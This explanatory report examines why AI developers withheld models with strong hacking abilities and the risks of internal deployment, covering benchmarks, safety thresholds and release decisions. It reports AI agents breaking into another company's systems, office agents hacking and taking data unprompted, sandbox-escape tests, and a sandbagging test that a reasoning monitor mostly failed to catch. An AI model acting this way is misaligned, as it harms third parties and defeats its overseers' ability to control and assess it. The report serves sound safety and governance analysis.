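# Withholding AI models with dangerous hacking abilities, and the risks of using them only inside the developer

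## Who uses a model at each stage, and what can go wrong

In 2026 some AI developers began to keep models off the market because the models had become too good at breaking into computers. An early case was Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic let a small number of partner organisations use it for defence and withheld it from everyone else outside the company. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model since February and continued to do so.

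Withholding a model reduces the number of people who could use it to attack others. It does much less to reduce the risk from the model itself, which still does work inside the company and may have wider access there than any customer would give it. The risk depends largely on who can give the model instructions and what it can access, and both change as the model moves from training towards public release.

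### From training to general availability

A model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at the tasks its developer sets. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

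During research, the developer's researchers instruct the model, often through automated tests and training exercises. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what it can access. It can still do damage outside the developer before anyone has put it to practical use. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a rule it adopted after the break-in.

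The version that researchers test can also differ from the one that others will use. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure what the model could contribute to biological weapons. But this means that the least restrained version of a model exists inside the developer, usually before the developer shares any other version with outsiders.

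The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares this with customer access. Customers reach the model through an interface that limits and logs each request, and the model they use cannot run code on the developer's servers. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools or choose a version with fewer safeguards. The model used internally may read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Its instructions can also come from another AI system, with little human involvement.

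Kwon and Casper describe what some internal set-ups allow, but practice varies. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI staff can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, the workplace messaging service Slack, stores of code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released alongside Mythos Preview, describes staff using that model for research, model training and security, sometimes with a person closely involved and sometimes not. Much of the time it worked as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by itself. It did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can enter which system.

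Tools, permissions and access of this kind are a model's affordances. Restricting them is the most obvious safeguard, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was assessing, and that limited affordances alone could not rule out any of the sequences of events it was worried about.

External deployment covers everyone else, from a few partners to the general public. Under limited access, the developer approves each organisation or person. The partners who received Mythos Preview maintain important software, and their terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Under general availability, any customer can sign up, including those whose purposes the developer cannot check. Later in 2026, Anthropic offered one new model both ways at once. It made the model generally available as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work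 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and offered it to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

A model that is "not released" is unavailable to the public, but its developer or others may still use it, whether rarely or every day. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two unreleased models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. One was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intended it for internal use only.

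Anthropic used Mythos Preview fairly heavily inside the company before announcing it. An early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review and six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. This order is normal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that leading developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff did, however, come to trust this model to an unusual degree. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes them using it "quite broadly", often with greater affordances and less human interaction than earlier models had. A model used only inside the company can also affect the models it releases. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported in July that Claude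 models were writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

### Flaws, zero-days, exploits and patches

Large programs contain mistakes. Most are only a nuisance, but some let an outsider make the program do something its makers never meant to allow, such as opening an account without the right password. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses such a flaw. A patch is corrected code that fixes the flaw, but it protects only the machines it is installed on. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to prepare and there is no patch to install.

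A case from May 2026 involves all four. Google's threat intelligence group reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular web-based tool for administering computer systems. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after a password. The criminals planned to use it against many targets. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that Google told the tool's maker, which led to a patch, and that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them.

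Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* lists some of the signs Google used to tell that an AI had been involved, including tidy, textbook-style explanatory notes in the code and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These signs are stylistic, so a more careful attacker would not leave them, and Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought there were probably many more such cases. Google also found that the criminals had used neither its own Gemini model nor Mythos. Six months later, attackers had gone from planning attacks to carrying them out. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that they were running groups of AI agents together to speed up break-ins that take several stages.

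Defenders need the same skill, because they also start by reading the code and looking for flaws. Attackers then write an exploit, while defenders write a patch and often an exploit too, because a working attack is the surest proof that a flaw is serious. Anthropic makes the same point about Mythos Preview, calling its abilities "inherently dual-use".

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, consider removing dangerous abilities from a model altogether. They report that the technique has so far proved elusive and might impair too many legitimate uses. If hacking abilities have to stay in the model, it matters a lot who uses them first. A defender who finds a flaw before any attacker does can prevent attacks by releasing a patch, provided that people install it.

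### Misuse, misalignment and honest error

Shah and colleagues classify the ways an AI system can cause harm partly by who the adversary is, if there is one. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who deliberately instructs the model to do harm against the developer's wishes. The criminals in Google's May report fit this definition because they used a model to find a way into other people's systems.

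In misalignment, the model acts against what its developer or user intends without anyone asking it to. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes tests in which the security company Irregular gave AI agents ordinary office jobs in a simulated corporate network: researching documents, helping with writing, and maintaining backups. While trying to finish these jobs, agents hacked the systems they were working in and took data out of them, although nobody had told them to attack anything or tried to trick them into it. The experiment shows that an agent given a harmless request can still act harmfully. It doesn't show how often this happens in real offices, because the network was artificial and Irregular designed the scenarios.

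An agent can also cause harm through an honest mistake. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent running a power grid that does not know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. The agent would have acted differently had it known about the line, so ordinary engineering remedies, such as testing and automatic safety checks, should help a good deal. An agent that breaks into a system to finish a backup is usually not missing a fact of this kind.

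The line between the last two is not firm, because it depends on what a model "knows". Shah and colleagues define misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, but they interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases that a model absorbed in training. In its risk update, Anthropic avoids this difficulty by classifying the action instead. It counts conduct that is self-evidently undesirable or that violates Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave, whether the model intended the resulting risk or produced it as a side effect. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Under either definition, stubbornness about finishing a task is enough to count as misalignment, even if the model has no hatred of people and no secret plan.

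Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has raised a fair objection to how freely people now apply the word "rogue". She told Scientific American in August 2026 that in several recent incidents the developers had built agents to find exploits, placed them in flawed or permissive environments, and got what they asked for: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her objection applies where agents were assigned to hack, although an agent that attacks a bystander instead of its practice target has still gone beyond what its developer intended. It hardly applies to Irregular's agents, which were assigned office work.

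Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. Against misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious ones, restrict access to vetted users and guard the weights against theft. Vetting users does little about a misaligned model, since the user may be honest. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better training and, in case that fails, limiting the model's access and monitoring it closely, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust.

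Either kind of harm can also happen before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a group that tests AI models, pointed out that a thief could take the weights, an employee could misuse the model, and the model could act on unwanted goals, even while still in training. The two kinds can also combine, for example when a malicious person helps a misaligned model.

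### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from documents that the developers write. A system card describes one model's abilities, testing and safeguards. A risk report assesses the overall danger from all of a developer's models, given its safeguards. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and risk reports at regular intervals. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, the company must explain what has changed. The Mythos Preview card was the first Anthropic published for a model it was not putting on general sale.

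These assessments go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for its earlier models. In the system card for two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

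A safety framework is the policy behind such documents. In it, a developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. To show that its safeguards are adequate, a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the model has the ability but the safeguards have withstood determined testers.

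Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company's practices line up with them. Frameworks do not always drive the most important decisions. Anthropic states that its policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after concluding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

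## Judging whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous

A capability threshold takes effect only when the developer decides that a model has reached it. For hacking, developers usually start with automated tests, which they can repeat on every new version, then run slower, more realistic trials. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did the same in September for Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra.

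### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Many hacking benchmarks imitate capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". One of these, Cybench, has 40 challenges from four contests. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview, ten times each, and the model succeeded every time. A benchmark is "saturated" when models score close to the maximum, because it can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about leading models.

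CyberGym is closer to real work. Each of its 1,507 tasks requires the model to reproduce a known flaw in a real open-source program from a general description. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. It suspected that the benchmark was essentially saturated, so 0.83 may be near the highest achievable score.

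Reproducing a flaw is also easier than exploiting it, so Anthropic built a harder test from the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier found ways to crash Firefox 147, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of these crashes and five trials on each, and asked it to develop one into an exploit that could copy a secret file. Almost every successful trial relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic reran the test without them. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test used Firefox's code without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success was not a complete break-in to somebody's computer.

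OpenAI's main public benchmark for Astra was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must build an exploit. It earns partial credit for steps along the way and full credit for running code of its choosing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

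### Tasks the model cannot have memorised

OpenAI questioned the perfect score because the flaws used in ExploitBench had been public for some time, so text about them, possibly including working exploits, could have been in Astra's training data. This is called contamination, and OpenAI found a clear example. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to complete the task. This was scored as a success, although part of the answer came from memory.

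To fix this, OpenAI switched to a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and wrote far less text in doing so. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its attack. These are better evidence of its hacking ability than any score, because it can't have memorised flaws that nobody had described.

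Testing models on privately written software also guards against memorised answers. SRE-Bench uses 262 compiled programs made from 19 private ones, and the model has to work out how they function without seeing the source code. With four attempts at each program, Astra fully solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new benchmark was almost saturated on first use.

Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, is more relevant to internal use. Its 22 targets resemble software in OpenAI's own systems, including programs that run code and filter network traffic. Astra succeeded against ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days. OpenAI says its security also relies on other barriers around this layer. Still, the result gives a company reason to doubt that containment that worked on its previous model will also work on a new one.

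Automatic scoring can also be inaccurate. OpenAI used a third benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, to test whether Astra could discover flaws in browser code. It found that the public scoring program did not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. OpenAI had a second AI agent check the answers and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

### Expert-led trials on real software

Most benchmarks give the model a rough idea of where to look. To find out whether Astra could work without that help, OpenAI's security experts tested it on a browser and an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the machine), both widely used and well protected. They gave it the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, AI agents working under its direction. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or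 steer the work. In ordinary AI-assisted research, a person steers much of the work, which makes it hard to tell how much the model could have done alone.

In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without the second attempt, the trial would have overstated what the model could do to a real user.

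Astra needed no more than 12 hours to exploit the operating system. It started as an ordinary user with few permissions and gained full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the computer before using this exploit, whereas the browser attack began when the browser opened a file.

Anthropic had already reported similar abilities in Mythos Preview, which found zero-days in both closed-source and open-source software. Anthropic treats work on real software as better evidence of ability than contest-style benchmarks.

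It is less clear how much of the success in *finding* flaws came from the model. Epoch AI found that the count of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to partners, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

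Epoch AI's evidence on building exploits is stronger. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. An attacker has to both find flaws and exploit them, but if older models were already good at finding flaws, a jump in the ability to exploit them could alone remove the main remaining obstacle to an attack.

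### Outside testers

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a particular result. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion needs many steps in the right order. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which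 represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The test could have understated the model's ability, because the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. A tester with too little money, time or skill will also do badly at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The version of the model matters too. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, the one that partners received, finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, it also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, and some public comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had used the weaker version without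 making this clear.

In another respect the simulation was too easy, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. In an outside test described in Anthropic's system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

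The main published outside test of Astra's hacking ability came from Irregular, which also ran the office-agent experiments. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rate rose from Sol's 14% to Astra's 63% on easy challenges, where the gain was largest, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

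However, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its extra protections on. In the browser challenge, for example, the testers had switched off the sandbox. But OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into the official release of a hardened browser. The results need not conflict, because OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 subagents and a total of 41 hours on that one target, but they do show that the assessment of a model's hacking ability depends heavily on who sets the test.

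Developers can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations under the first version of its policy didn't use basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting error was probably small.

A model's ability would be harder to judge if it did badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI tested whether it could detect this by instructing Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform. The experiment does not suggest that Astra held back on its hacking tests, where its scores were very high anyway. But a low score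 from a future model would be less reassuring than it used to be.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

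A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no person helping, it can discover zero-days and turn them into working exploits, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in the kind of danger as well as its size. High means a large increase in a familiar threat, such as more of the attacks that criminals already carry out. Critical means a kind of threat with no close precedent. Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

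A High model needs safeguards before it is deployed to customers. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's reason is that a model able to defeat sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's means of controlling every other risk. The duties for a Critical model start during development, because it could do damage while the company was still training or testing it.

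The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development of any such model until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra came close before the update was finished. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026.

OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by setting "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, but no single score decides the outcome. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, along with anything that might make them misleading. The group can ask for a deeper study, such as an expert-led trial, before it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who then decide. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out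 its abilities.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after test results arrived over the previous few days. It had not yet established that Astra met either condition.

The framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. Acting early makes sense during development because OpenAI was already running Astra while testing it. If the company had waited for proof that Astra was Critical and the proof had come, it would have spent weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls, whereas acting on a false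 alarm would have caused some delay. OpenAI therefore tightened its security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. By then the company had built the replacement set of recent V8 flaws, which addressed the concern about contamination, and could cite the expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

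This closely follows the zero-day condition, but the published evidence does not strictly prove that Astra meets it. OpenAI's experts described attacks on one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's zero-days were in targets that were not fully hardened. Whether these amount to "many" hardened critical systems, or to exploits of "all severity levels", is a matter of judgement. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose stronger safeguards, which is the safer mistake if Astra does not meet the condition. Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI said in the same announcement that its new safeguards were sufficient and that it planned to make Astra available soon.

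### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July and has no equivalent of OpenAI's cyber thresholds. Its four thresholds cover helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon, replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This fits Anthropic's statement that the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company instead based that decision on what it had seen the model do.

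Version 3 also changed what a threshold means. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to bring the risks from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. This is a real problem, but the change also leaves outsiders with fewer firm promises they can hold Anthropic to. The company still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

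Anthropic now relies heavily on risk reports, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires these reports to cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. They must always cover internal models that carry out fully autonomous research on a large scale. The threshold for misaligned AI also largely concerns internal use. Anthropic worries that a model used widely at an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. Hacking ability could make such sabotage easier, but the threshold depends on how much the company relies on the model and what the model can access, as well as on its skill.

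Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse risks that include hacking, weapons and harmful manipulation. Each misuse risk calls for both deployment measures and security measures, which protect the model from theft. In a post that it has since updated, Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

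When a model has reached a critical level, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before the model becomes generally available, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The rules for internal use are narrower. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the previous version, 3.0, had extended these reviews to large-scale internal use at certain levels, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* specified that these were levels of ability in AI research. If so, a model that was very good at hacking but poor at AI research would need a review before Google released it, but not necessarily before Google's own engineers began using it widely. OpenAI's framework would require safeguards for both release and internal use.

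An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders and OpenAI's executives can reject the group's advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

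## Deciding whether to hold a model back from the public

A developer can't decide whether to release a model from a dangerous score alone. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking and released it with safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, although its policy has no threshold for hacking. The case for withholding depends on timing, especially whether defenders can repair enough software before attackers get an equally strong model.

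### The argument for a head start

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's reasoning. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as did fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software until something crashes. When fuzzers first spread, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but open-source projects now rely on fuzzers for protection. Carlini and colleagues are less confident about the next few years, when attackers could gain more than defenders if developers release such models carelessly.

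Their argument for a limited release has four premises:

1. The model finds serious flaws faster than people fix them.
2. Attackers could use the model as soon as they had access to it.
3. Defenders need time with the model before attackers get it.
4. Rivals will soon have models as good, so the time is short.

Showing that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed requires counts of both over several months. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. That figure is weak evidence, because the search was only weeks old and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 patches, according to figures copied by the open-source security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's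 disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. The number of reported but unpatched flaws had therefore roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

These counts are rough. Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release unannounced, and 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company removed duplicate reports from the November totals, but the May total may still contain some. Outside security firms had checked the other 1,862 reported flaws, though, which is still nearly three times the number of patches.

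The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers. Companies repairing their own code move faster. Users of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker, publicly available model. The first premise is therefore well supported for volunteer-run software, but less well supported for companies with security staff.

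The premise about attackers needs evidence that people with little skill could get working attacks cheaply. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues also spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen problems, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) stresses that a real attacker would also have to get into a network and avoid notice, two obstacles that the British government's tests left out. These obstacles matter less to criminals who can choose among thousands of badly defended targets.

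The premise also holds only if safeguards would not stop attackers. If a developer could reliably block requests for attacks and allow everything else, it could sell the model to everyone. Anthropic acknowledged in its May update that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to do this. Later that year, it judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5.

Defenders need time to install patches as well as to write them. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits for machines that had not yet been updated. The software industry customarily waits 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A head start of a few days would therefore help defenders very little.

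The prospect of rivals building equally capable models makes the matter urgent, but it also limits what withholding can achieve. A developer with a ten-year lead could wait until maintainers had fixed nearly every vulnerability, but waiting would gain almost nothing if a rival were going to release an equal model next week.

### The Mythos Preview decision

Fortune magazine revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic mistakenly made a draft blog post public, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in several security companies fell 5% to 11%. Anthropic had also privately warned senior American officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites.

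On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It would instead give the model to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, through a programme also called Project Glasswing. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's researchers had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

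Anthropic aimed eventually to let customers use models of this class at scale, but it set no date, and it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. A footnote in the system card states that the decision against general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic could therefore have put Mythos Preview on sale without breaking its own policy, and it deserves credit for doing more than it had promised. But because no written rule required the decision, outsiders had no standard for judging whether it was right or when it should end, and another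 company with a similar policy could have released the same model.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits by turning flaws into components of an attack and combining these into a complete one. Carlini and colleagues got working exploits for the Firefox flaws from Opus 4.6 only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

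Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* adds the risk that customers could accidentally trigger the model's hacking abilities. Many people run coding agents on their own computers, with access to their files and permission to install software. An accident with an earlier model might delete files, but an agent as skilled as Mythos Preview could do damage well beyond the user's machine. Withholding the model protected customers from this risk, but Anthropic still faced it when using the model itself.

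Understanding AI calls Mythos Preview the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 whose developer delayed general release for fear of harm to society. OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because it worried that larger versions would produce convincing misinformation. That concern turned out to be overblown.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has found 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers patch 30 a week. If the developer withholds the model for 26 weeks and nobody else has one as good, maintainers will have patched 780 flaws by the time attackers get such a model, leaving 220 open. If a rival releases an equally good model after 12 weeks, maintainers will have patched only 360, leaving 640 open.

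Only the patches that maintainers finish before an equal model becomes available count as a benefit of withholding. Their number is the weekly patch rate multiplied by the planned head start or the time until the rival's release, whichever is shorter. Maintainers will keep working after the rival releases its model in week 12, and will have patched 780 flaws by week 26. But they would make those later repairs whether or not the first developer withheld its model, and attackers can meanwhile use the rival's model to find flaws that are still unpatched. After week 12, withholding the first model any longer protects nobody from the rival's model.

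The patch rate matters as much as the length of the head start:

| Patched per week | Open after 12 weeks | Open after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 740 |
| 23 | 724 | 402 |
| 30 | 640 | 220 |
| 60 | 280 | 0 |

The row for 23 a week uses roughly the rate at which maintainers patched the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard between 22 May and 2 November. At 60 a week, maintainers would finish in the seventeenth week, and a longer head start would be pointless. Doubling the patch rate has the same effect as doubling the head start, and it may be easier, since a developer can pay for help with patches but can't control when its rivals release their models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

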